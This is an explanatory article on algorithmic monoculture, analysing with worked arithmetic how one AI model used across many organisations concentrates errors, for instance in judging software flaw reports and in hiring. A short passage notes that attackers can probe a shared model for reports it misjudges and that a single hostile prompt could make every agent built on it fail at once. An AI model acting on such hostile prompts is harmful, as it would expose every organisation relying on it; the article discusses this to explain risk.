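# Shared errors when one AI model makes decisions in many places

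## What it means for many decisions to share one model

When many organisations use the same AI model to make the same kind of decision, its mistakes recur wherever they use it. People who work separately also make mistakes, often more of them, but theirs tend to fall on different cases and partly cancel over many decisions. Researchers call reliance on one model *algorithmic monoculture*, a term borrowed from farming by way of computer security. Deciding whether to share a model is hard because it can be more accurate than each person it replaces and still expose everybody to the same mistake at once.

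Security teams often have to decide whether the fix for a newly reported software flaw can wait. Suppose a thousand organisations run the same file-transfer program, and a researcher publishes a report of a flaw in it. According to the report's first page, an attacker needs a login, but the program ships with a guest account switched on, a detail that appears much further down. Each organisation's security team pastes the report into the same AI model and asks whether the fix can wait until next month's maintenance. The model misses the guest account each time and answers yes. All thousand organisations then leave the flaw unfixed for the month, and an attacker who works out how to get into one can get into the rest.

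Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand analysts do the job instead, and that each of them misjudges one report in fifty, as does the model. Over fifty reports, the analysts make about a thousand mistakes in total, and so does the model when it is used in a thousand places. But the analysts' mistakes are spread across the reports, with a different twenty or so people wrong on each, while the model's all fall on one report. For any given report, some 980 of the analysts' organisations fix the flaw promptly, and the others may notice. When the model is wrong, nobody is left to disagree, and every team that compares notes with another finds the same answer and is reassured. In *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, Alberto Chierici, Alistair Reid and Simon O'Callaghan point out that a failure common to every system looks just like confirmation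 from the outside.

The comparison slightly overstates how independent the analysts' errors are. People who took the same courses and read the same misleading first page will also make mistakes together, so the two cases differ only in degree.

### Terms

A *deployment* is one place where someone uses a model, such as a company's security team or an app. *Bias* is error in the same direction each time a similar case arises. A model that underrates every flaw whose report mentions a login is biased in this sense, though it treats no group of people unfairly. *Noise* is error that varies from one decision to the next and tends to cancel out over many decisions, as when an analyst rates one flaw too low on Monday and a similar one too high on Thursday.

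A *shared error* is the same mistake on the same case in several deployments, like the guest account that a thousand organisations left open. It differs from bias, because two companies can have models that are biased in opposite directions and share no errors. Noise can also become shared error. If a vendor runs its model once on each flaw and sends the answer to every customer, a random mistake in that run reaches all of them.

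*Error correlation*, with the symbol ρ, expresses how far two decision-makers err on the same cases. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Where each decision is simply right or wrong, and the two error rates are p₁ and p₂,

ρ = (P(both wrong) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two teams each get 10% of reports wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of reports, and ρ would be 0. If both are wrong on 5.5%, ρ is 0.5. The product p₁p₂, here 1%, is the simplest form of an *independence baseline*, the joint error rate to expect if decision-makers erred independently at their own rates.

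In a *monoculture*, all or most decision-makers of one kind use the same model or very similar ones. Flaw-ranking would be a monoculture if nine in ten security teams relied on a single vendor's model. In a *polyculture*, decision-makers use different models or methods, such as a mix of several vendors' models, fixed scoring rules and their own analysts. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defines monoculture more strictly, as the use of one algorithm for every decision of a certain type. The looser definition is more useful to a buyer because real deployments can have a lot in common without being identical.

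### Four levels of sharing

1. Identical model and prompt. A thousand companies buy one service for ranking flaws and leave its settings alone.
2. Same model, local instructions. Each company adds its own list of servers and its own rules about downtime.
3. Different products on one base model. Two vendors take the same underlying model, train it a little further and sell it under their own names.
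4. Separately built models trained on similar data. Two developers start from scratch, but from much the same public text.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, a workshop paper by Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), gives figures for three of these. The researchers asked four small, freely available models questions with one true and one false answer, from a test built around common misconceptions. Copies of one model with the same prompt had an average ρ of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The average was below 1 because a language model picks its words partly at random. When the researchers reduced that randomness, ρ between copies of Llama rose from 0.54 to 0.85.

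Local instructions lowered the correlation between copies of a model. Ten copies that each had a different role in the prompt (a sceptic, a Bayesian, a domain expert and so on) had a ρ of 0.44, against 0.60 when they all had the same prompt, with no detectable loss of accuracy. Between separately built models, ρ was 0.40, so on these questions well-chosen prompts produced almost as much variety as using different models. This may not hold elsewhere. The researchers wrote the roles to make the copies reason differently, whereas a company that pastes in its maintenance calendar isn't trying to do that and may get much less variety. The models also date from 2024, and Begin and colleagues warn that a test of popular misconceptions may inflate the correlations.

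They give no figure for different products built on one base model. This omission matters because buyers are most likely to mistake this level of sharing for diversity. The two products have separate names and contracts, and perhaps quite different interfaces. Further training by each vendor may remove some of the shared errors, but a gap in the base model's knowledge will probably survive in both. Buyers can't always find out whether two products share a base model. Connor Toups, who led a study of commercial AI systems at Stanford, complains in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that his team knew nothing about the systems' underlying models or training data.

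Separately built models can also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, examined more than 350 models. According to Gradient Institute, the models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, and the correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

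*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It correlates the gap between each forecast and the outcome. On that measure, two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would score a perfect 1, even if they had nothing in common except not knowing the answers. Some of the answers may also have leaked into the training data. These correlations are therefore not directly comparable with the 0.40 from Begin and colleagues, which measures something different.

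Explanations for why models from rival companies make similar errors are still partly guesswork. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests overlapping training text, similar architecture and the late stage of training in which developers steer a model towards answers that people prefer. There is some direct evidence about that last stage. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3 from before and after it, and found that ρ between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger. This shows that the stage makes copies of one model more alike, but not whether it also makes different companies' models more alike.

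### From crops to operating systems to algorithms

The farming comparison rests on real losses. Bruce Schneier, in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), cites the Irish potato famine of 1845–9, when a single rot spread through genetically identical potatoes. A closer parallel is the American corn blight of 1970. Most of the hybrid seed planted that year carried one trait, which seed companies had adopted because it made hybrid seed more efficient to produce. A new race of fungus was especially destructive to plants with that trait, and the country lost about 16% of its corn crop, worth some $8 billion in today's money. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) argues that the epidemic, which lasted a single season, was the unlucky result of a useful advance, though textbooks have often blamed breeders for ignoring the danger of uniformity.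 Jerald Pataky, of the University of Illinois, describes a series of changes in corn, each of which solved a specific production problem. Organisations that each pick the best model on the market could likewise arrive at uniformity without anyone choosing it for its own sake.

*Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) applied the idea to computers. It argued that identical machines are cheaper to build and easier to maintain, but that their uniformity becomes a weakness when it replicates errors or gives an attacker something to exploit. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security specialists on the dominance of Microsoft Windows, turned the argument into a public dispute. The report distinguishes redundancy from diversity. A spare machine protects against random breakdowns, but protecting against an attack on a flaw that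 both machines share requires a machine of a different kind. Similarly, asking one model twice guards against random errors but not against the model's biases.

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University responded to the usual warning about software monocultures by looking at how attackers behave. In 2007 they held a workshop on the US Air Force's plan to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008) reports the findings. Experts can set up one standard configuration with great care, which removes the set-up mistakes that the workshop believed to be attackers' most common way in. However, any flaw in the software itself becomes more dangerous because every machine has it. In a mixed network where machines trust one another, an attacker needs to break into only the weakest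 machine, and variety offers more targets to choose from. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that the usual warning "oversimplifies and misleads". They recommended combining a monoculture with automated diversity, which makes small random changes to each copy of a program that disrupt an attack without changing what the program does.

Schneier, one of the seven authors in 2003, conceded in his 2010 essay that diversity requires money and expertise, and that two systems are little better than one. He also noted that computers with the same operating system have different firewalls and settings, which helps explain why the Storm worm reached at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims. This last point applies well to AI, where the checks around a model can differ even when the model is the same.

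The older analogies fit AI badly in another respect. A weakness shared by potatoes or operating systems does harm only when a blight or an attacker strikes, but a model can misread a report under ordinary conditions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) centred their analysis of hiring on this point in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They showed that a more accurate algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions once every firm uses it, even if nothing unusual happens. They noted that concern about algorithmic monoculture was already common, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits them with formalising it.

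In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues looked at outcomes for individuals rather than average quality. If many employers build on the same models or datasets, the same applicant may be rejected everywhere, an effect they called *outcome homogenization*. Toups, Bommasani and others then looked for it in nine commercial systems for text, images and speech. Stanford HAI reports that in every setting they studied, the systems all failed or all succeeded on the same case more often than the baseline predicted. When one system improved, the gains went mostly to people whom the other systems already classified correctly. The study found a pattern in the systems' outputs, but Toups points out that the researchers cannot trace the effect on anyone's life because nobody outside the vendors knows where these systems are used.

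### Where opinion divides, and what to settle first

Critics who see a distinct danger in shared models, among them Bommasani and Kathleen Creel of Northeastern University, worry most about the person whom every system gets wrong. An odd algorithm at one employer is a nuisance, but if every employer uses it, it can shut someone out of a trade. Hedden and Raghavan think the critics have overstated their case, partly because, if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whichever algorithms the firms use. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a doubt about measurement, since the amount of monoculture an analyst finds depends on the baseline and on which models and questions are compared. Manish Raghavan co-wrote both papers and helped prove the 2021 theorem. These views are compatible, since a shared model may do harm, but often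 less than people fear, and the extent of sharing may still be hard to measure.

Anyone deciding about a particular model first needs to know how bad a shared error would be. If a thousand simultaneous mistakes do just a thousand times the harm of one, sharing adds nothing to the expected loss and the more accurate model is the better choice. If the losses compound, as when one working attack opens a thousand networks, the next question is whether the model's accuracy is enough to outweigh that. The answer will usually depend on how much of the error the deployments share, which has to be measured because vendors' names are a poor guide to it. The organisation then needs to know what it can vary. Rewording a prompt costs almost nothing, while a second model, a different source of evidence or a human reviewer costs much more, and each is worth paying for only to the extent that it errs on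 different cases.

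## Working out when shared errors do more harm than scattered ones

A thousand organisations that each misjudge 5% of flaw reports will make 50 mistakes per report on average, whether or not they share a model. Sharing a model concentrates those mistakes on a few reports. Whether this adds harm depends on how the harm from each mistake changes as more organisations make it at the same time.

### The same average with a wider spread

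Let N be the number of deployments and p the chance that any one of them gets a given report wrong. The average of a total is the total of the averages, however closely the parts are related, so the expected number of errors is Np for every value of ρ. Correlation affects the variance, which is the average squared distance from that expected number. To find it, add up each deployment's own variance, p(1 − p), and then the covariance of each deployment with every other, ρp(1 − p). There are N terms of the first sort and N(N − 1) of the second, so

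variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

*Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, by Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, gives the same formula and draws on loan defaults and failures in computer storage. The formula assumes that every deployment has the same error rate and that every pair of deployments has the same correlation. If the correlations differ between pairs, their average can replace ρ.

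Independent decision-makers would have a variance of just Np(1 − p), so the square bracket measures how much the correlation inflates it. Dividing N by the bracket gives the effective number of independent decisions,

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

This is how many unrelated decision-makers would show the same spread in the share of them that err. For a thousand deployments with an error rate of 5%, the two formulas give these values (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and so counts errors):

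| ρ | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 23 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 69 | 9.9 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 138 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 218 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 7 to 69, because a thousand deployments form almost half a million pairs and each pair adds a little to the variance. In the last row, all thousand deployments err on 5% of reports and none errs on the rest, so the number of errors per report averages 50 but is always either 0 or 1,000.

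Adding deployments doesn't help much either. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a million deployments are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. Begin and colleagues saw this limit in an experiment. They had copies of one model bet against each other on test questions and used the market price as the group's answer. With a correlation of about 0.70 between the copies, ten were equivalent to roughly 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy. The formula doesn't strictly describe a market, where agents with more money have more influence, but it predicted the lack of improvement well.

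### What averaging can and cannot remove

The same arithmetic applies when someone pools many judgements into one, for instance by averaging severity scores. Suppose each score equals the true severity plus a bias b that all the judges have in common, plus noise that is independent from judge to judge and has variance σ². For an average of N scores,

mean squared error = b² + σ²/N.

Suppose every judge has read the same misleading first page and so rates flaws one point too low on a ten-point scale, with random noise of two points either way. A single score is then typically off by about 2.2 points. Averaging a hundred scores reduces the error to about 1.02, and averaging a million reduces it to 1.00. Adding judges makes the average more precise but leaves it one point too low. Someone who knew the size of the bias could correct for it, but finding that out takes evidence from outside the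 group.

Correlated noise sets a similar limit, because it contributes σ² divided by the effective number, which stops growing at 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out such limits for sources with related estimation errors, concentrating on errors that follow a bell curve. They found that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low". This result is relevant to any organisation that plans to check a model by running it again.

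### Counting the cost

None of this yet shows that sharing errors is harmful. If each mistake does 1 unit of harm however many others occur with it, independent and fully shared errors both do an average of 50 units per report, which is 5% of 1,000. An organisation that could withstand the bad reports would have no reason to prefer either.

Suppose instead that the first 100 failures on a report each do 1 unit of harm, and every further one does 10 because the people who could help are already busy. Independent errors hardly ever reach 100, which is seven standard deviations above their average, so their expected harm is still about 50. When a shared model fails, the first 100 failures do 100 units of harm and the other 900 do 9,000. This happens 5% of the time, so the expected harm is 5% of 9,100, or 455. Sharing a model makes the expected harm about nine times as large, even though the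 expected number of mistakes is the same.

Let C(k) be the total harm from k simultaneous errors, so that C(k)/k is the average harm per error. If that average is highest when all N deployments fail together, no arrangement with the same error rate p can do more expected harm than full sharing, whose expected harm is p × C(N). If the average is lowest when all N fail together, full sharing does the least expected harm. If the average is constant, the arrangement makes no difference. The choice therefore depends on whether errors do more or less harm on average when all the deployments fail together, which people in the business can often estimate even if they are unfamiliar with ρ.

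The expected cost also depends on how many failures responders can handle at the lower cost. If they can handle only 20, independent errors cost 320 on average and shared ones 491, so the ratio falls from nine to about one and a half. With no capacity, both cost 500. Under this rule, sharing adds the most harm where responders can cope with the ordinary flow of mistakes but not with a surge. Where the ordinary flow already overwhelms them, scattered errors also have a high cost, so sharing adds less harm.

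Partial sharing is harder to price, because ρ fixes the spread of the errors but leaves their pattern open. Hisakado and colleagues compared several distributions with identical error rates and correlations and found very different shapes, some with a separate peak at the point where everybody fails. Two of their distributions, applied to the thousand deployments with ρ at 0.1, show what is at stake:

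- In one, a failure common to every deployment strikes about one report in 190, and on all the others the deployments err independently at a rate of 4.5%. The expected cost under the original overload rule is about 92.
- In the other, reports vary smoothly in difficulty. More than 100 deployments err on about one report in six, though hardly ever more than half of them. The expected cost is about 166.

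Both distributions have 50 expected errors and a standard deviation of 69. If harm came only when nearly all the deployments failed together, the first distribution would be much worse. A buyer who measures ρ should therefore also count how often most of the deployments fail together. In the betting experiment by Begin and colleagues, the agents were all right or all wrong on far more questions than independent errors would produce, which resembles the first distribution more than the second.

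### Why harm might outgrow the number of mistakes

**Limited repair capacity and dependence between organisations.** The overload rule has a counterpart in cyber insurance. Policies often promise a team of experts to help a victim get back to work, but an insurer has a limited number of teams. Hillairet and Lopez (2020), in *How to anticipate the impact of a massive cyber attack?*, note that if many policyholders need help at once, either the cost of helping each one rises or the insurer can't honour its contracts. They estimate how likely this is by combining a model of how an attack spreads with a model of the insurer's response. They also say that public data on response times during massive attacks are lacking, so for now the tenfold figure in the overload rule is a guess.

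*Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) simulates an insurer that can assist five policyholders a day, where each cyberattack makes further attacks more likely. Over 10,000 runs, the number of attacks exceeded the insurer's capacity more often when nobody intervened to slow them. The figure of five is illustrative. The paper also notes that stopping the spread may mean interrupting business, which has its own cost.

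There is better evidence that ordinary repair work is already behind. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports Verizon's figures for more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 these organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to help with patching. The growing backlog makes a surge more dangerous for organisations that still have some slack, but for those with none it moves the comparison towards the 320 against 491 above.

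The opposite mistake can also overload people. Hendrix and Faler describe a week of outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies. The outages suggest that hurried patches are breaking systems. If a thousand organisations installed a faulty fix on the same night because of a shared model's bad advice, they would all need the same engineers the next morning.

When organisations depend on one another, shared errors can do more harm than scattered ones even if there are plenty of engineers. *Cyber-contagion model with network structure applied to insurance* (Hillairet, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) borrows a model from epidemiology that sorts organisations into those open to infection, those infected and those no longer spreading it. An outbreak grows if each infected organisation infects more than one other on average, and this number is proportional to how many organisations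 are open to infection. Suppose it would be 2 if all thousand organisations had left a flaw unfixed, and the attacker starts with ten victims. The model then ends with about 800 victims. If only 50 organisations are open, the number falls to 0.1 and the outbreak dies out after about 11 victims. Since the shared model leaves everybody open only 5% of the time, the expected number of victims is 40 with shared errors and 11 with scattered ones.

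Those inputs are invented. Even for the published version, Hillairet and colleagues had no data on digital links between industries, so they used economic flows instead. The links need not be digital, since a factory can stop because its supplier has. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) extends this kind of model to firms' revenue and describes the use of epidemiological models in cyber insurance as still at an early stage.

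**Attackers who reuse a mistake.** An attack is worth building only if the expected gain from its victims exceeds the effort. Suppose an attack takes 100 units of effort and each victim yields 1 unit. Attackers will not bother when scattered errors leave 50 organisations unpatched, but they will when a shared error leaves a thousand unpatched. Scattered errors then cause no successful attacks, while shared errors cause an average of 50 per report, although the number of mistakes is the same. The advantage of scattering disappears once an attack takes less than 50 units of effort.

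Attackers' reuse of software flaws is well documented. Hillairet and colleagues recall that WannaCry and NotPetya, two worldwide attacks a few weeks apart in 2017, both exploited a flaw known as EternalBlue. WannaCry hit around 300,000 computers in 150 countries within days. NotPetya still found victims after WannaCry had made the danger widely known, so many organisations can leave the same flaw unfixed even without advice from an AI model.

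A shared model also gives attackers an advantage, because they can test reports on it in advance. The 5% error rate applies to reports that arrive by chance. An attacker who feeds a hundred reports into the same model will find about five that it misjudges, and can then concentrate on those. Testing the private opinions of a thousand analysts would be much harder. Gradient Institute warns that a single hostile prompt can make every agent built on one model fail at the same time, which would let an attacker create the mistake instead of searching for it. In either case, the error rate on reports an attacker selects or writes may be far above 5%.

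Correlated errors make teams disagree less often when one of them is wrong, and disagreement gives teams a reason to look again. Suppose each team misjudges 5% of reports. If errors are independent, a team that has misjudged a report and asks one other team will hear a different answer 95% of the time. If errors are correlated, the chance that the second team is also wrong is p + ρ(1 − p), where p is the error rate and ρ is the correlation. That chance is 14.5% at a correlation of 0.1, 43% at 0.4, and 100% when all errors are shared.

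Shared errors do more harm when they last longer because no disagreement between teams exposes them. Suppose that teams with scattered errors compare notes and correct them within a day, whereas a shared error survives for the 30 days until the next maintenance. Scattered errors then leave an average of 50 organisation-days of exposure per report, and shared errors leave 1,500. The real gap may be smaller, since analysts may never compare notes or may settle a disagreement the wrong way.

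Kleinberg and Raghavan give a different reason to value an independent opinion. After hiring the top candidate on its list, a committee can hire the next one down or draw up a new list independently. In many natural models of ranking, the best remaining candidate on the new list is better on average than the second choice on the old one. The new list helps even though it is no more accurate, while a copy of the old list would give the same second choice.

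Having a person check the model's advice before each decision restores dissent only if the person sometimes rejects that advice. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student essay on risk in organisations, cites a preprint study of 1,372 participants in which about 80% followed an AI's recommendation when it was wrong. Their confidence went up whether the advice was right or wrong.

### When one failure is enough

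In some systems, a single mistake is enough to cause all the damage. Suppose a thousand offices share a network, and an attacker who gets into any one of them can reach the rest. If each office decides independently and errs on 5% of reports, the chance that none of them errs is 0.95 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 20 billion trillion, so a breach is practically certain. Even with only 14 offices, a breach is more likely than not.

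If all the offices use one model with the same error rate, the attacker gets in on 5% of reports, so sharing cuts the expected harm by a factor of twenty. Independent analysts would each have to err on no more than about one report in 20,000 to do as well, which would be hard for an analyst to achieve.

The arithmetic is the same as in the overload case, but here the low counts matter. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011), a paper on loans, shows that correlation makes unusually low counts more likely as well as unusually high ones. Where any failure is a disaster, the only good outcome is zero failures, which a shared model achieves on 95% of reports. The average harm per error is also lowest when all the failures happen together, because the thousandth open door adds no harm beyond what the first caused.

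Partial sharing gives little of this benefit. With a correlation of 0.1, the chance of a breach is still about 88% if reports vary smoothly in difficulty. If that correlation comes from a rare common failure instead, a breach remains almost certain, because the offices still err independently on nearly every report.

The advantage of full sharing also shrinks over time. A shared model with a 5% error rate has a 64% chance of letting an attacker in at least once over 20 reports, and a more than 99% chance over 100. It still fails on only about five reports in a hundred, while the independent offices let an attacker in every time, and this difference matters if the network can recover between breaches. If the first breach is fatal, the shared model mostly just delays it. The calculation also assumes that attackers don't choose among reports, but one who can test the model will go straight to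 the reports it gets wrong.

Most organisations face a mix of the two cases. Inside one company's network, a single unpatched server may be enough for an attacker, which favours using one carefully tested method everywhere. Between companies that don't trust each other's machines, the damage is more likely to depend on how many fail in the same week, which favours variety. So a company could reasonably want its own offices to share a model and its competitors to use a different one.

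### What would turn a shared error into a catastrophe

A missed guest account becomes a catastrophe only if five things happen in sequence. Most of the exposed organisations have to receive the same wrong answer, and they have to act on it. The mistake has to concern a flaw that attackers can use widely, and somebody has to use that flaw before anyone corrects the mistake. The damage then has to spread, or exhaust the people who repair it, faster than the organisations can recover. If each step had a 50% chance given the ones before it, about 3% of such mistakes would end in catastrophe. The 50% figure is arbitrary, but the calculation shows why a high correlation between errors doesn't by itself make a catastrophe likely.

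Some of the steps have happened separately. WannaCry showed that attackers can use one flaw to break into hundreds of thousands of computers within days. In July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in 78 minutes and, by an estimate that Hatmi cites, cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. That shared error involved no attacker, and it was obvious because the machines stopped working, whereas a flaw that a model has wrongly called harmless goes unnoticed until someone exploits it.

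Both incidents involved identical software, though, and extending their lessons to identical AI advice is partly conjecture. The correlations that Begin and colleagues measured on test questions don't show how closely a thousand security teams' decisions would match after each team overruled some of the answers. Attackers would plausibly query a popular model to find flaws it underrates, since the search takes little effort, but neither WannaCry nor NotPetya is an example of this.

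It is also uncertain how often an AI's failures will coincide with other bad events. Hatmi simulated an organisation of 200 employees who rely on one AI system and found that average errors fell by 38% while the worst quarterly losses rose by 56%. The simulation assumes that the AI becomes less reliable in the 8% of quarters when an outside shock makes good decisions most valuable. Much of the extra loss follows from that assumption, and the worst quarters would be milder if the AI's failures were unrelated to the shocks. The assumption is somewhat plausible, since a new kind of attack is both dangerous and unlike anything in the training data, but Hatmi calls the result a stress test, not a forecast.

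The least certain part is how the damage grows when many failures happen at once. The jump in damage from 1 to 10 at the hundredth failure keeps the arithmetic simple, but real responders can work overtime, borrow staff from elsewhere or decide which victims can wait. The damage might level off after the first rush, or jump again once hospitals and power companies are among those waiting. An organisation can run an exercise to find out how many simultaneous failures its own responders could handle. Finding out the same for a whole economy would require data on response times, which Hillairet and Lopez could not find.

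## Deciding whether a more accurate shared model is worth it

In the comparisons so far, the shared model had the same error rate as the people it replaces. Organisations usually adopt a model because they expect it to make fewer mistakes, so they need to know how many fewer it must make before the gain outweighs the harm of making the same mistakes everywhere at once.

### The break-even error rate

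Take the thousand organisations and the overload rule again, under which the first 100 failures on a report do 1 unit of harm each and every further one does 10. A failure of the shared model then does 9,100 units of harm, so if the model errs on a fraction q of reports, its expected harm is 9,100q. Independent analysts with a 5% error rate do 50 units of harm on average. The two are equal when

q = 50 / 9,100 ≈ 0.55%.

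A model that errs on 1% of reports, a fifth as often as the analysts, would therefore still do nearly twice as much harm.

This standard is too strict for most real cases, because people also make mistakes together. Suppose that 4% of flaws are confusing, perhaps because the first page of the report misleads, and that 40% of organisations misjudge each of these. On the other 96% of flaws, about 3.5% of organisations err, so the overall error rate is still 5%. A confusing flaw produces about 400 failures, which do 100 + 3,000 = 3,100 units of harm. An ordinary flaw produces about 35 failures, which responders can handle at the lower cost. The analysts' expected harm is then

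0.04 × 3,100 + 0.96 × 35.4 = 124 + 34 = 158,

and the break-even error rate rises to 158 / 9,100, or about 1.7%. The model now has to make about a third as many mistakes as the analysts, where before it had to make a ninth.

All these inputs are illustrative, and the least certain is how much more each failure costs once responders are overloaded. The break-even rate depends on it as follows:

| Harm from each failure after the first 100 | Break-even against independent analysts | Break-even against analysts who share some errors |
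|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.55% | 1.7% |
| 30 | 0.18% | 1.5% |

Independent analysts almost never cause an overload, so a higher overload cost weakens only the case for the model. Analysts who share some errors also cause overloads, and when the model is compared with them, the break-even rate never falls below about 1.3%, however high the cost. A buyer who can't estimate the cost of an overload can therefore still learn a lot from how often the current analysts err together.

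The correlation alone isn't enough to find the break-even rate. It is about 0.11 among the analysts who share some errors. The two patterns compared earlier both have a correlation of 0.1, but they lead to losses of 92 and 166 units, which would put the break-even rate at 1.0% and 1.8% respectively.

Some conditions favour the shared model. If responders can handle only 20 failures at the lower cost, the break-even rate is 3.3% even when the model is compared with independent analysts. If one failure is enough to cause all the damage, as when a thousand offices share one network, the shared model can be the better choice even if it errs more often than each analyst.

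A very low error rate is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a model errs on fewer than 0.55% of reports, a buyer would have to test it on about 540 reports and find no mistakes. For a threshold of 1.7%, about 170 reports would be enough. A model that makes no mistakes on 100 reports could still have an error rate of nearly 3%.

### How separate choices can leave a group worse off

The break-even calculation compares every organisation using the model with none using it, but each organisation decides only for itself. Kleinberg and Raghavan used a mathematical model of hiring to show how such separate decisions can go wrong.

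Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of several candidates, whose true values the firms can't observe. Each firm first chooses how to rank the candidates. It can use its own human evaluator, who works independently of the other firm's evaluator, or buy a ranking from a vendor whose algorithm is more accurate but gives every customer the same ranking. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

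Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Let the rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard description of ranking errors in which every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2 for the human evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm, an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. A firm can then expect a hire of this value:

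| The firm's own choice | If the other firm uses its evaluator | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm does better by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore switch, and each ends up with 6.19, slightly less than the 6.21 it had before the algorithm was available. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows down every driver.

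The loss occurs because the firms no longer correct each other's mistakes. The best candidate misses out if a shared list ranks her last, which happens 12.4% of the time, but with separate lists she misses out only if both firms pass her over, which happens 11.6% of the time. The algorithm is slightly better at leaving out the worthless candidate, but not by enough to compensate.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this trap exists under two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must still be worth more, on average, than the next candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires later must do better, on average, when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, even though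 together they would do better if neither did.

The Mallows model always meets these conditions, and so do bell-curve errors with three candidates, but other kinds of error do not. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by copying its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. Under another standard model, the Plackett-Luce model, copying makes no difference.

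The trap also occurs only within a narrow range of accuracy. In the example with three candidates, the algorithm must put the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, the firms won't both adopt the algorithm, and above it they both gain from doing so. The loss in the example is about 0.2%. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in one case with three candidates and bell-curve errors, and with three firms and four candidates they found 0.551 per firm against 0.552. Larger losses are possible, particularly if a bad hire can cost more than he or she produces. Sharing can then turn an overall gain into an overall loss. For most buyers, though, the result shows that an algorithm's accuracy for one user doesn't determine whether it is good for the group, but it is only weak evidence that a much more accurate algorithm does harm.

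### What many separate evaluators can find

Separate judgement can be worth far more when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) analyses a model in which each firm scores every applicant, and the score equals the applicant's true value plus a random error. Firms make offers to everyone above a cut-off, and applicants take the offer they like best. With a shared algorithm, each applicant has one score, which passes the cut-off either at every firm or at none. With separate evaluators, an applicant needs only one score above the cut-off, so their highest score determines whether they get an offer.

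Suppose Alice is a stronger candidate than Bob, but a single evaluator has a 25% chance of scoring Bob higher. As more evaluators score them both, the chance that Bob's highest score beats Alice's shrinks towards zero, provided that very large errors are rare enough, as they are when errors follow a bell curve. Each applicant's highest error then settles at about the same figure, so their highest scores differ almost entirely because of their true value. With enough firms, nearly all hires come from the strongest candidates, even if each firm's evaluator is much less accurate than the shared algorithm.

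Applicants may still prefer the shared algorithm. In the same model, everyone it places in a job gets their favourite firm. With separate evaluators, people who can send more applications also have an advantage, because each application is another chance of a high score.

The result reverses when very large errors are more common. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, studied *long-tailed* errors, where an error known to exceed some enormous size will almost certainly exceed it by another point or two. Suppose most recruiters misjudge an applicant by a point or so, but occasionally one mixes up two files and wildly overrates somebody. With enough recruiters, firms set their cut-offs so high that nearly everyone who passes does so because of such a mix-up. Mix-ups happen to weak applicants as easily as to strong ones, so hiring approaches random selection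 as the number of recruiters grows. With a single shared score, hiring would still reflect whatever information the score contained.

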